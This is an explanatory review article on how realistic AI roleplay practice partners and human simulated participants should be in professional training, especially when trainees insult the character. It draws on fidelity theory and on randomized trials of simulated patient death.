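# Realism and protective deviation in AI roleplay simulators for professional training

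## Practice partners, realism and the ways of departing from it

Roleplay simulation trains professionals by having them rehearse difficult conversations with someone who plays the patient, client, colleague or employee. Medical schools have used it since the 1960s. The person playing the role is called a *simulated participant*, or SP; "standardized patient" is the older name for those who play patients. More recently, developers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play these roles. A character played by a language model for this purpose is an *AI practice partner*.

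Some trainees insult the character, threaten it, or direct slurs or sexual remarks at it. This conduct counts as *trainee abuse* when the exercise does not call for it. A real person in that position might go silent, cry or quit. A designer may want a different response to protect the trainee, the human role player, or the people the trainee will later manage or treat. That response may be less realistic, and it is far from obvious how much learning would be lost.

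### From programmed patients to language models

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first SP in 1963 at the University of Southern California. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows had earlier managed the patients for a neurology board examination, and one of them described a hostile physician who had examined him uncomfortably. When told that someone would speak to the physician, the patient said he had already "fixed" him by moving his Babinski sign, an abnormal reflex of the big toe, from one foot to the other. Barrows saw that a person could produce neurological findings at will. The story also bears on abuse, because the physician presumably had no way to connect the puzzling reflex with his own hostility and so could not learn from the patient's response.

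Barrows then coached an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis. He based the character on a real patient, including the patient's anxiety, and wrote a checklist on which the SP recorded what each student did. He and Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Medical schools across the country complained to his dean, and one comment on the debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School". Barrows set a demanding standard of realism. ASPE, the association of SP educators, attributes to him a definition in which a skilled clinician cannot tell the coached person from an actual patient, and the portrayal includes emotion and personality as well as symptoms.

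The method spread well beyond neurology, and the survey *Simulated patients in medical education* describes its use worldwide, both in the health professions and outside them. Gormley, Driscoll and Ní Chianáin (2026), in *When I say … Simulated 'patients'*, prefer "participant" to "patient" because these people also play relatives and carers. They object to "standardized" because real patients are not standardized, and to educators who speak of "using" SPs, as if they were equipment. They ask for protections that include *de-roling*, the steps by which a role player or learner leaves a role after a scene.

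Managers have long rehearsed through roleplay too, but it is expensive because it requires experienced facilitators and group sessions. Teacher training shows how software came to replace the human partner. *Enter* (Haynes, 2025), a review of virtual-reality classrooms for student teachers, starts with systems of the early 2010s in which a trained operator used a voice changer to play several animated pupils at once. Mursion, a commercial successor, supplied operators remotely and expanded into corporate training. In a 2024 prototype by Docter and colleagues, ChatGPT generates the pupils' replies, so no operator is needed.

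### How an AI practice partner works

A language model produces text that plausibly continues the text it receives. To turn one into a practice partner, a developer writes role instructions that describe who the character is, what has happened, and how the character feels and behaves. At each turn, the software sends the model these instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns the character's next line. The instructions can be short. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) lists examples from a counseling course with 30 AI patients. One patient, Katrina, plays down her thoughts of self-harm and "opens up gradually with empathy". Another, Adam, declares romantic feelings for the therapist and turns defensive when the therapist holds to a boundary.

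Feedback usually comes from a second set of instructions. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication*, Wilhelm, Ding and colleagues (2025) built CommCoach, in which a manager types to an AI supervisee while an AI coach comments in a parallel pane. When the coach faults a message, a warning triangle appears beside it, and the manager can discuss the fault with the coach or rewrite the message and see how the supervisee would have answered the new version. In *Primer*, Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three agents: a mentor prepares the student, a practice agent plays the counterpart, and a feedback agent reviews the record afterwards. Simulation educators call the talk that sets the rules before a scene the *prebriefing* and the guided review after it the *debriefing*.

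How such a character reacts to an insult depends on its *contingency*, meaning how closely its behavior is tied to the trainee's. Human SPs often work from an *escalation script*, a set of rules for which trainee behavior makes the character calmer, angrier, more withdrawn or ready to leave. Docter and colleagues did this numerically, giving each of their simulated pupils a "mood factor" that shifts with the trainee's actions. Most AI clients for therapy training lack such a mechanism. According to *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026), their behavior comes mainly from fixed persona descriptions, local instructions or narrow feedback loops, without an explicit model of how the interaction should develop.

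When the designer does not specify how a character should behave, the model follows its own tendencies, which are often too agreeable. Experts who reviewed the AI client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found that its agreeableness left trainees little chance to practice repairing a rupture or setting a boundary. The character also may not end the conversation. Wilhelm and colleagues did not design an ending for CommCoach's conversations, and they point out that chatbots are built to continue indefinitely, whereas conversations at work have natural stopping points.

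All of this affects *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulation matches reality physically, in its events or in the emotions it evokes. Fidelity depends on a *fiction contract*, the participants' agreement to treat a scene as real even though they know it is not.

### Eight answers to one insult

Suppose a trainee manager is giving feedback to a simulated employee about a run of late reports. When the employee begins to explain, the trainee says, "you're useless, stop talking." The table lists eight possible responses. A *protective deviation* is a response that is less realistic than what the portrayed person would probably do, chosen to protect the trainee, the role player or others. An *in-character consequence* is a realistic negative result of the trainee's conduct within the story. A *time-out* is a pause in which the role player steps out of the role so that someone can coach the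 trainee or stop the scene.

| Response | In the example | Realism and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | The employee falls silent, then agrees to everything | Realistic for many employees; protects nobody |
| Show hurt | The employee's voice drops; the remark has plainly stung | Realistic; protective only so far as the trainee notices |
| Set a boundary in character | The employee will discuss the reports but objects to the insult | Realistic and protective at once, if this employee would dare |
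| Impose an in-character consequence | The employee walks out, or complains to human resources | Realistic and protective at once, if plausible for this employee |
| Forgive or soften unrealistically | The employee thanks the trainee for being frank | Protective deviation if the designer chose it to protect someone; otherwise a flaw |
| Call a time-out | The role stops and a coach steps in | Protective deviation |
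| End the session | The software closes the conversation | Protective deviation |
| Report it | An instructor or employer receives the record | Protective, and outside the story |

Submission belongs at the top of the list because its realism is easy to underrate. *Is It Me or You?*, an experiment on abusive bosses, measured four reactions: accepting the treatment, complaining to a higher authority, thinking of quitting, and hiding one's anger while waiting to get even. *Et tu Brute?* describes a growing body of evidence that links abusive supervision to silence, on the theory that people under strain conserve their remaining resources. Both works concern responses to abusive supervision, which the second defines as sustained hostility, so a single outburst may provoke a milder reaction. Consulting Magazine (2026) reported a survey of 1,000 US employees in which one in four had kept quiet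 about misconduct they saw or suffered. Their most common reasons were that reporting would change nothing (56%) and fear of retaliation (36%).

A realistic portrayal of an employee falling silent can look like success to the trainee, who told the employee to stop talking and saw the employee stop. The scene does not show the harm, which lies in what the employee now thinks and will no longer mention. High realism could therefore reward the conduct that the training is meant to correct, unless a debriefing reveals this harm.

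Boundaries and consequences avoid this difficulty, but their realism depends on who the employee is. A specialist with another job offer might well walk out, but someone on probation probably would not, especially in a company where managers discourage complaints. In the same survey, 47% said that their managers actively discourage them from escalating harassment or discrimination complaints. Instead of making an employee respond unrealistically, a designer can write a different employee who would object, which keeps each scene realistic. However, a course with only outspoken employees would still misrepresent the workplace, and its graduates might come to interpret silence as consent.

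Unrealistic forgiveness is the hardest of the eight to classify from outside, because deliberate kindness and a model's built-in agreeableness produce the same words. Readers can therefore learn something about the effects of softness from a study of an over-agreeable AI client, but not whether anyone applied it where it was needed.

A time-out openly stops the fiction. In *A Verbal De-escalation Standardized Patient Workshop for Third- and Fourth-Year Medical Students*, Shenai, Fulmer and colleagues (2024) let any student who got stuck call one. The standardized patient then stopped interacting while the student discussed with a partner what to do next. No student called a time-out in the twelve recordings the team sampled. If a pause depends on the trainee asking for it, it may never happen, and a trainee seems unlikely to ask during an insult. Boston University's guidance for physicians'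 roleplay also gives this power to the facilitator, who may stop the scene whenever the learner seems anxious or lost. In solo practice with an AI partner, the software would have to make that decision.

Ending the session stops the conversation just as a walkout does, but an employee who leaves gives the trainee a consequence to think about, while a window that closes may look like a fault or a punishment. Reporting can also happen within the story, as a complaint to a fictional human resources department, or outside it, as a record sent to the trainee's real employer. A real report need not change the scene, but trainees who expect one will behave differently from the start. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that practice tools could come to be used for surveillance and performance evaluation, which would damage employees' trust. Mollick and colleagues want educators to tell students beforehand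 that the characters are AI, that the system records the session, and who can see the records.

### Four causes of the same words

"You're useless, stop talking" can come from at least four states of mind, and the person who needs protection changes with each.

The trainee may simply lack skill. It is hard to interrupt a defensive employee without sounding contemptuous, and people misjudge how they sound. Wilhelm and colleagues interviewed 17 managers, one of whom dislikes conflict and said her words can come off as passive-aggressive when she means to be empathetic. Others admitted they did not always know how colleagues perceived their tone. The people at risk here are the trainee's future employees. It would help them if the trainee saw the effect of the remark, but a character who shrugs it off hides that effect.

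The trainee may instead be *boundary testing*, which means provoking the character to see what it will tolerate or whether it will leave its role. AI partners somewhat encourage this. CommCoach lets a user try a line, watch the reaction and go back, and several managers valued it as a place to push their limits. Someone who types an insult out of curiosity may be using the tool much as its designers hoped. A human SP playing the employee hears the insult whatever the trainee's motive. If the employee is software, perhaps nobody needs protecting, but the fiction contract has weakened and the rest of the session may teach little.

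A hostile trainee may feel contempt for the character, or for the kind of person the character represents, and practice that goes smoothly could confirm that contempt. Future employees need protection, as do any SP and any fellow trainees who are watching.

The last possibility is that the trainee is in distress. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), novices practiced with AI patients designed to resist advice. Some found this useful, but one found the patient "very cold" and came away "a tiny bit discouraged in myself", and several felt rushed because the replies arrived almost instantly. Discouragement is far from abuse, and the study does not connect the two, but a trainee under that kind of pressure could plausibly snap at the character. In that case, protecting the trainee comes first. A formal complaint from the employee would be instructive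 for a careless trainee but could make things worse for one who is already struggling.

Software has little evidence for telling these apart. It receives a line of text, which in voice systems may be wrong. Mollick and colleagues note that transcription errors can make an agent respond to words the student never said. This is a strong reason not to end or report a session because of one remark. If the agent shows realistic hurt instead, the trainee's response provides more evidence. A trainee who apologizes was probably clumsy or upset, one who repeats the insult may mean it, and one who tries something more outlandish is likely testing the system, though none of these signs is reliable. A time-out makes it possible to ask the trainee directly. In the workshop run by Shenai and colleagues, the partner was scripted to begin a time-out by asking the student what had caused it.

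### What "costs learning" has to mean

Whether a protective deviation reduces learning depends first on what it is compared with. A trainee who practices with a simulated employee who forgives everything may learn more than one who has no practice, but less than one whose employee objects. A trial that compares AI practice with a lecture, or with no practice, therefore cannot show whether softening the character did harm. Testing that requires two groups who do the same exercise with the same employee and differ only in how the employee reacts to an insult.

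It also depends on the skill being practiced. The trainee in the example could be learning to deliver criticism clearly, to notice that a remark has hurt, to hold back under strain, or to repair the relationship after an outburst. A walkout might teach restraint, but it leaves no chance to practice repair in that scene. Forgiveness keeps the conversation going and gives the trainee more practice in delivering criticism, but it removes the signal that would teach them to notice harm.

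Conclusions about whether training works can also depend on whether a study measures confidence at the end of a session, performance in a new scenario some weeks later or conduct toward real employees. Most of the easily available evidence is gathered at or soon after the end of the session. Ratings of realism do not measure even these early effects on trainees. Mental-health professionals judged the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) realistic and potentially useful for training, but the paper states that this does not establish better performance in real clinical encounters. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) compares conversations with the two kinds of client, which bears on fidelity but leaves open what the trainees retained. Mollick and colleagues say their own sessions with teachers do not establish Primer's effect on learning.

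Protection needs measuring too. Even when softening a character doesn't impair learning, the loss of realism is justified only if the softening reduces distress for the trainee, strain on the SP, or later mistreatment of employees.

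## What theories of simulation say realism is for

Softening a character can reduce learning only if realism helps the trainee learn. Designers of training systems long assumed that it does. *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations* describes their traditional practice of copying the target environment and its devices as closely as possible. The aim was *transfer*, the use of a skill in a setting other than the one where the person learned it. If a simulator gives the same cues as the job and requires the same responses, the trainee should have little to relearn at work. Any difference might teach a habit that fails on the job. A simulated employee who thanks the manager for an insult seems to be such a difference.

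### The challenge from cheap simulators

Tests of medical equipment gave this assumption little support. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, objected that most studies had compared a simulator only with no training. They gathered 24 studies comparing the performance of trainees who used high-fidelity simulators with that of trainees who used low-fidelity ones. Trainees improved with either kind. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic simulator, and the average differences ranged from 1% to 2%. Sherbino, in *Simulation Education*, describes a randomized trial of training in removing stones through a scope passed up the urinary tract, in which a Styrofoam cup and two drinking straws worked as well as a high-fidelity bench model.

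The 24 studies don't show that softening the simulated employee would make a difference of a percent or two at most, because they covered listening to body sounds through a stethoscope, surgical technique, and complex tasks such as resuscitation, and a difficult conversation is a different kind of task. Although the straws looked nothing like a ureter, a learner who pushed the scope the wrong way would presumably have felt it go wrong. A forgiving employee does not give learners that feedback.

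Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, give a reason why resemblance might matter so little. While reviewing the research, they could not rate the simulators' fidelity consistently. A mannequin's head might count as low fidelity for practicing intubation and high fidelity for passing a tube through the nose to the stomach. One team member asked why dead animal tissue should rate below plastic. The team recommends replacing the word "fidelity" with *physical resemblance* and *functional task alignment*, the match between what the simulator demands of the learner and what the job demands. They think designers can reduce resemblance with little or no loss as long as the functional match holds.

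The manager's task in discussing late reports is to criticize the employee's work while noticing how the employee takes it. The employee's face and office only add physical resemblance, so a designer can probably leave them out. A voice is a borderline case, since people can hear hurt in it. But the employee's reaction to an insult is part of the task. So the argument that a school doesn't need an expensive mannequin does not justify a character who forgives everything, unless the exercise is about something else, such as stating the criticism clearly.

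### What later writers have answered

Writers on simulation still use the word "fidelity". Pico (2026), in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, cites newer comparisons, on intubation and on nursing students' decisions, that again found similar performance with simpler equipment. Pico also acknowledges that some educators believe high fidelity immerses learners and prepares them for crises, but replies that these benefits come from how well the design fits the skills being taught. On this view, "high fidelity" should mean deliberately matching realism to the learning goals. That definition makes it almost true by definition that high fidelity helps, so a designer still needs an independent way to find out which features of an employee's reaction matter.

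Evidence on that point is thin. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* looked beyond medicine and found that greater fidelity does not always improve transfer. Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning* describes a pilot in which 360-degree video motivated learners but did not raise their exam scores, and concludes that the gap Norman and colleagues identified has not fully closed. An earlier paper, *Distributing menus to hungry learners*, argued that simulation was taking over the teaching of communication skills without adequate evaluation.

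Other writers think the debate overlooked the kinds of realism that matter most. Clarke, Ilgen and Regehr (2023), in *Fostering Adaptive Expertise Through Simulation*, argue that tightly scripted scenes turn practice into puzzles with one clear answer, whereas real problems are ambiguous. They call the missing quality *epistemic fidelity*. Their remedy includes *productive failure*, in which learners struggle with a problem hard enough to engage them but not so hard that they give up. An expert then builds on what they tried. An employee who forgives an insult at once gives the manager nothing to work out, but one who goes quiet poses a good problem of this kind, because the manager must work out whether the silence means agreement, fear or anger.

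In *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation*, Brazil (2022) asks designers to reproduce power, hierarchy and professional boundaries, and warns that lessons from team training may otherwise fail to transfer. The paper is about clinical teams, but its advice applies easily to a manager who controls an employee's appraisal. An AI playing that employee has no job to lose, so the designer has to write in a reason for the character to hold back.

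### Physical, conceptual and emotional fidelity

Most of these disputes become clearer once "realism" is divided up. In 2007 Dieckmann, Gaba and Rall separated three ways of thinking about it, and in the same year Rudolph, Simon and Raemer adapted their terms. Rudolph, Raemer and Simon (2014), in *Establishing a Safe Container for Learning in Simulation*, define the resulting three kinds:

- *Physical fidelity* is how closely the simulation approximates what a person would see, hear, touch and smell.
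- *Conceptual fidelity* is how far events follow plausibly from causes. It is present when a patient's responses, including emotional ones, make sense given what the learner did.
- *Emotional fidelity* is how far the simulation produces the feelings a learner would expect in a similar real situation.

A typed conversation with an AI employee has almost no physical fidelity. It could still have a good deal of conceptual fidelity, but it loses that when the employee thanks the manager for an insult. The evidence from cups and straws mainly concerns physical fidelity, so it has little bearing on this loss.

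Rudolph and colleagues use "realism" only for the learner's perception, which can differ between two people in the same scene, partly because their experience differs. *Simulation* (2025), an essay on realism in medical training, explains immersion partly by the memories of sensation and feeling that clinicians bring with them. A manager who has watched a colleague go silent after a harsh remark may therefore feel uneasy after only a short pause in a typed conversation, while a new manager may mistake the same pause for a slow connection.

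### What the two sides of a fiction contract owe each other

Dieckmann and colleagues used the fiction contract to explain how people engage with scenes that are plainly unreal. The term comes from the novelist and critic Umberto Eco, and Dieckmann, in *Simulation*, distinguishes it from the willing suspension of disbelief, which a reader can do without anyone else's agreement. As Rudolph and colleagues describe the contract, the instructor agrees to make the scene as real as is reasonable and admits its limits, and the learner agrees to act as if it were real. They propose that this agreement affects how much a lapse in realism matters. Without it, learners who perform badly tend to protect themselves by blaming the simulation. For example, a manager whose simulated employee walks out could easily say that no real employee would have done so.

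This is a theory drawn from related research and from experience with more than 6,000 debriefings. Rudolph and colleagues say they cannot be sure that their practices always improve engagement.

The contract also doesn't clearly rule out insults. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, found that many learners take "act as if it were real" to cover only technical procedures, and they want educators to say that it includes professional conduct toward patients and role players. A trainee who is testing boundaries breaks the contract, but a manager who habitually belittles staff keeps it by doing the same in the simulation, and that honesty is useful to a coach. The prebriefing should therefore state a rule against abuse separately, particularly when a human SP will hear the words.

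Dieckmann describes a simulation as reality minus some things (X) plus others (Y), a formula that helps to classify protective deviations. Dieckmann also argues that unrealism can be useful because it can make people question their habits, though it risks misunderstanding. Unrealistic forgiveness removes the consequences an insult would have in a real conversation. A time-out adds a chance to stop and think, and it preserves cause and effect in the story, since the employee can still be hurt when the scene resumes.

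### What ambulance crews would and would not overlook

Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and two Swedish colleagues (2026), in *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, asked working ambulance clinicians which lapses in realism they minded. They put eight two-person crews through one scenario, with a fully equipped ambulance and no time limit. One actor played a breathless patient and another a bystander. The researchers interviewed each crew for 10 to 20 minutes immediately afterwards.

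The clinicians largely accepted fake medicine vials, small fixed cameras and an unfamiliar emergency bag, which they compared to changing workplaces. They were more disturbed by the lack of a proper dispatch phase and drive, when a crew normally prepares itself. It also bothered them that they had to speak their checks aloud to get readings, because an experienced clinician takes a pulse while talking and never mentions it. The patient also did not seem ill enough. One clinician praised the actor's posture and labored breathing but heard no wheeze and concluded, "She's not actually sick."

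None of this ended anyone's participation, and most participants found the case credible, though one man found it harder to immerse himself without really inserting a needle. Breaks in the sequence of events or in their own routines bothered participants most, and the props mattered less, which fits the emphasis on function over appearance. The study cannot show that these lapses reduced learning, because the researchers used only one scenario, built it for research, and measured no skills. Interviewing colleagues together may also have discouraged some complaints.

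The clinicians noticed that relatives' panic came across mainly in words, whereas in life they would see it in faces and bodies. A text-only AI employee has the same limitation. Some clinicians had also learned from earlier courses to expect a "twist", and stayed on guard for one that never came. Managers who have met several explosive AI employees may likewise become careful only because they expect another outburst.

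### Contingency, or why patience and hostility can fail alike

Conceptual fidelity requires a character's reactions to make sense given what the trainee did. A character can fail by being too kind or too harsh. Suppose the trainee runs the scene twice, first with the insult and then saying instead, "I want to hear the reasons, but let's settle the dates first." An endlessly patient employee promises to do better both times, while an arbitrarily hostile one accuses the manager of bullying both times. Neither character helps the trainee tell which line was better, even though the hostile one is more unpleasant to talk to and might well seem more challenging.

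A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the hostile employee walks out of three scenes in ten whatever the manager says. What could teach the manager something is the difference between two probabilities:

P(walkout after an insult) − P(walkout after a civil interruption)

Here the difference is 30% minus 30%, or zero, the same as for the employee who never leaves. The scene teaches managers that rudeness and courtesy have the same effect. It may even teach busy managers to prefer insults, because an insult is quicker than tact.

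Contingency is easy to confuse with agency and case fidelity. *Agency* is the trainee's power to change how the scene turns out. An employee who winces at every insult but always signs the improvement plan has some contingency but gives the trainee little agency. *Case fidelity* is how closely the character keeps to the case as written. A forgiving employee who states every fact about the late reports correctly can have high case fidelity even if he reacts the same way to everything the trainee does.

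A simulator can make outcomes depend on a trainee's conduct without attaching a fixed penalty to each offense. Alinier and Oriot favor linking a simulated patient's survival to the learners' performance, and they report that learners feel tricked when the right treatment brings no recovery. But they also think the patient should sometimes die after good care, so that learners do not expect good performance to always bring success. Likewise, a courteous manager should sometimes meet an angry employee, though the odds of an angry response need to shift with the manager's conduct. A trainee cannot see those odds in a single scene, which is a reason to offer several attempts or a debriefing that explains them.

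Realistic timing matters as well. Pico warns that if a simulated patient deteriorates slowly to give learners time to find the solution, they may make decisions that suit the exercise but would be wrong in a clinic. Similarly, a simulated employee who objects only after the third insult could teach a manager that the first two have no consequences.

Realism and contingency can even conflict. If the employee would hide the hurt in life, a faithful portrayal gives the manager almost no signal. A designer might then make the hurt easier to see. This departure from realism plausibly increases learning, so realism and instructiveness need to be measured separately.

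### Stress, mental load and the case for limiting realism

Both sides of the fidelity debate appeal to the limits of attention. Pico argues that realistic surroundings spare learners the effort of imagining what is missing, which leaves more attention for the patient. But Pico also accepts that detail adds to learners' mental load when it does not serve the learning goal, and Hamstra and colleagues similarly argue that lifelike but irrelevant features distract. Both claims can be true if realism helps where the learner is looking and hinders elsewhere. Alinier and Oriot cite this idea as a "circle of focus", inside which the simulation needs to replicate reality.

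Emotion complicates the question of realism because it is part of what learners need to practice handling in a hard conversation. According to Pico, learners who never meet strong feelings in simulation may first meet them at work, and emotional scenes are easier to remember. Too much emotion can make a person freeze or suppress the memory, and people who have lived through something similar are at particular risk. Rudolph and colleagues say that limited doses of negative feeling about mistakes can motivate learning. They want learners to feel safe enough to be uncomfortable.

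Alinier and Oriot recommend easier scenes for people new to simulation, so that they gain confidence. But they also observe that beginners may take an unrealistic scene at face value because they have no experience to correct it, and so might need the most realism of all. A simulator could meet both needs by making a character's reaction milder while still basing it on what the trainee said. If the trainee says "you're useless, stop talking", the employee could quietly say that the remark was hurtful, without crying or threatening to resign. A struggling trainee could bear that reply, and it would still differ from the reply to a civil interruption. The risk of stress is therefore a much better reason to soften consequences than to remove them.

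### Deceiving learners for their own good

If a character forgives an insult to protect the trainee, it also misinforms the trainee about how people respond. Alinier and Oriot defend a good deal of "benevolent deception" in simulation. They argue that learners have agreed to enter a realistic situation that may include surprises, that the deception is meant to benefit them, and that a good debriefing can explain what was hidden and restore trust. They draw on long experience as educators and do not test these claims.

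They also describe where deception causes trouble. A role player posing as a senior nurse may give wrong instructions to see whether learners object, and some learners are angry or distressed afterwards that they obeyed. Clinics sometimes send in SPs unannounced, which benefits the health system by showing how clinicians really behave but may leave the clinicians feeling betrayed. Alinier and Oriot note that always letting the patient survive, though kind, is arguably also a deception about real life.

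What the learner gets wrong seems important here. Lights under a mannequin's skin imitate the bluish color of a patient short of oxygen, and a learner who never finds out how they work has lost nothing. But a manager who believes that the employee took the insult well has learned something false about the subject of the course. Consent is also a weaker defense in this case, because the trainee may have agreed to some deception, but the staff they later manage did not, and those staff will bear the consequences if nobody corrects the false belief. Disclosure would answer much of this objection. Alinier and Oriot want educators to tell learners afterwards when they have slowed or sped up events, and a coach could similarly tell the trainee that the software was set to make the employee forgiving.

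### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about the three main responses to trainee abuse.

| Theory | Unrealistic softening | Pausing the scene | In-character consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance aids transfer | Harms learning | Harms it somewhat, since work has no pause button | Helps if this employee would really do it |
| Functional match to the task | Harms only if noticing or handling the reaction is part of the skill | Harmless, unless the skill is keeping one's composure without a break | Helps if the skill includes foreseeing or repairing the damage |
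| Fiction contract | Weakens engagement if the trainee notices | Harmless if the prebriefing mentioned it | Helps if plausible; otherwise the trainee blames the software |
| Contingency | Harms if courtesy gets the same reply; a milder but distinct reaction harms little | Helps if pauses reliably follow abuse | Helps if it depends on the insult; useless if random |
| Productive failure | Removes the failure to learn from | Helps if a coach builds on the trainee's attempt; harms if it comes too early | Helps if the trainee can analyze it and try again |
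| Stress and mental load | Helps a trainee who is near the limit | Helps such a trainee most | May overwhelm such a trainee |

An experiment could separate several of these theories by giving the same simulated employee three reactions to an insult: forgiveness, a quiet objection and a walkout. If contingency matters most, the quiet objection should teach restraint about as well as the walkout, and both should teach it better than forgiveness does. If resemblance matters most, the best reaction should depend on the employee, and a walkout should work only when that employee would plausibly leave. The theory of stress and mental load implies that the ranking depends on the trainee, with the walkout doing worst among those who arrived anxious.

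## Trials in which the simulated patient dies or is kept alive

Medical educators have run similar experiments with manikins, the life-size dummies on which clinical teams practice emergencies. An instructor controls the manikin's pulse and breathing, and therefore whether the patient lives. Many instructors kept the patient alive whatever the learners did because they feared that a death would distress the learners. A patient who survives fatal mistakes is a protective deviation, as is a simulated employee who thanks the manager for an insult. Several research teams have randomized whether the patient died and then tested the learners weeks or months later. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether sparing learners a harsh outcome reduces how much they learn, although most of them tested something slightly different.

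### The argument over letting the patient die

*Simulation Death of a Simulator* (2018), a National League for Nursing blog post, makes the case for keeping the patient alive. It cites a survey in which 28% of respondents felt emotional distress during an unexpected simulated death. The post suggests that such a blow to a nurse's self-esteem could worsen that nurse's later care, and recommends doing no harm until research shows a benefit.

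*Simulated Mortality—We Can Do More* (2017) argues the opposite, that instructors should sometimes let learners fail and the patient die, because this can improve long-term performance. Death is also common in the emergencies being simulated. Khanduja, Bould and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario*, cite an estimate that fewer than 55% of adults whose hearts stop in a hospital survive the resuscitation itself.

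Much depends on why the patient dies. In *Experiences of medical students and nursing trainees from unexpected death*, Hinzmann, Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues (2023) repeat Leighton and Dubas's distinction between three kinds of death: expected deaths, which the instructor warns learners about; unexpected deaths, which the instructor secretly plans; and deaths that result from something the learners did or failed to do, such as giving an overdose. A simulated employee who walks out because the learner insulted them resembles the third kind, but most of the trials used deaths that the instructor had secretly planned.

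Realism is easier to justify in courses about death itself. In a course that Hinzmann and colleagues ran in Munich, trainees were trying to revive a man with advanced cancer when a nurse brought in a document in which he had refused life-saving treatment. The 15 trainees interviewed described feeling helpless and kept asking themselves what they could have done differently, but they also felt better prepared for a patient's death. *Patient death in simulation-based medical education* describes a course in which students must diagnose the death and break the news to relatives. The patient dies whatever they do, and instructors tell them beforehand that a death is possible. The dispute is mainly about deaths in scenes meant to teach something else. By the same reasoning, showing an employee's distress is easier to justify in a course on how managers hurt people than in one on how to phrase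 criticism.

### What the pooled trials found

Rajendran, Ezhilkugan and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Simulated Patient Death on Learner’s Stress and Knowledge Retention*, gathered six randomized trials with 384 learners. They could combine four of the six to estimate the effect on stress. Because the trials used different questionnaires, they expressed the effect as a standardized difference:

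(average stress after a death − average stress after survival) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The result was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.09. If stress scores follow a bell curve, the average learner whose patient died was more stressed than about 74% of the learners whose patient lived, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The interval corresponds to a range of 57% to 86%, so the true effect could be slight or large.

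The trials' results also varied, and the reviewers calculated that 68% of the variation reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance. Leaving out a single trial of 50 residents lowers the estimate to 0.39. Rajendran and colleagues rated the evidence that death raises stress as low in certainty.

Five trials tested what learners retained. The reviewers counted three in which learners retained more when the simulated patient died, one with no difference and one in which they retained less. The count modestly favors realism, but it combines trials that compared quite different things.

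### Endings that ignored what the learner did

Fraser, Huffman and colleagues (2014) reported the harmful result in *The emotional and cognitive impact of unexpected simulated patient death*. They trained 116 final-year medical students on a simulated 70-year-old woman who was losing consciousness after swallowing aminosalicylic acid. Training groups were randomly assigned to a version in which she was transferred to another service or one in which her heart stopped and they could not save her. Students whose patient died reported more negative emotions and slightly higher cognitive load, or mental effort (7.63 against 7.25).

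Three months later, every student treated a man poisoned with a different substance, ethylene glycol. The odds that examiners rated a student competent were 0.37 times as high among those whose first patient had died as among the other students. If half of the other students passed, for example, about 27% of those whose patient had died would have passed. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.14 to 0.95, so the harm may have been severe or barely noticeable. Because the second poison was new to the students, the result reflects how well they applied their training to a new case as well as how well they remembered it.

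Later trials did not find the same harm. In *The impact of simulated patient death on medical students' stress response* (2016), DeMaria, Silverman and colleagues gave 26 people a standard course in advanced life support and then a simulated emergency that ended in death or survival. By the end of the scene, heart rates had risen by 29 beats a minute in the death group and 19 in the survival group. Six months later, the two groups did equally well on knowledge and skills. But a trial with 13 people in each group can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation or more.

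*Experiential Education About Patient Death Designed for Undergraduate Nursing Students* reports a larger comparison, of 124 senior nursing students assigned to scenes in which the patient either was rescued or died. Both groups gained the same amount of knowledge, but their emotional scores differed.

Khanduja and colleagues designed their trial to fix weaknesses in the earlier ones. They thought medical students were too inexperienced to show how clinicians react to a death, so they recruited residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training. Each resident led a team through a 13-minute cardiac arrest, with two actors playing a nurse and a respiratory therapist. The manikin either regained a heartbeat or died, regardless of what the resident did. Three months later, the residents led a similar resuscitation. Raters who did not know which group each resident was in scored videos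 that stopped before the outcome.

The researchers had expected the patient's death to impair learning. Among the 46 residents who completed both sessions, the average score for leadership, communication and other crisis skills was 29.4 in each group, on a scale from 6 to 42. On an 18-item checklist of technical steps, the death group scored 11.8 and the survival group 12.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The identical averages for crisis skills don't prove that the death had no effect, because the intervals around them are compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction.

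The simulated death upset residents. Right after the scene, they scored 7.4 points higher on a 20-to-80 anxiety scale when the patient had died than when the patient had lived. The debriefing reduced the gap to 3.7 points. The researchers also divided each resident's rating of how demanding the task was by their rating of how well they had coped. Psychologists interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that the person felt threatened by the task. The ratio averaged 1.33 when the patient had died and did not differ reliably from 1 when the patient had lived.

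That distress may fade. Philippon, Bokobza and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of simulated patient death on emergency worker's anxiety*, randomized 25 teams of emergency staff in Paris and analyzed 120 people. The simulated patient was a 35-year-old man whose heart either recovered after three shocks or never did. The researchers measured anxiety about facing a life-threatening emergency before the training and again one and three months later, but not straight after the scene. At one month it had fallen by 6.6 points in the death group and 6.0 in the survival group. At three months it was 9.5 points below its starting level in the death group and 5.6 below in the survival group. The researchers suggest that training with a patient who dies prepares staff for emergencies. But the death group had started 2.5 points more anxious, so it had further to fall, and the two groups' scores at three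 months were too close to tell apart.

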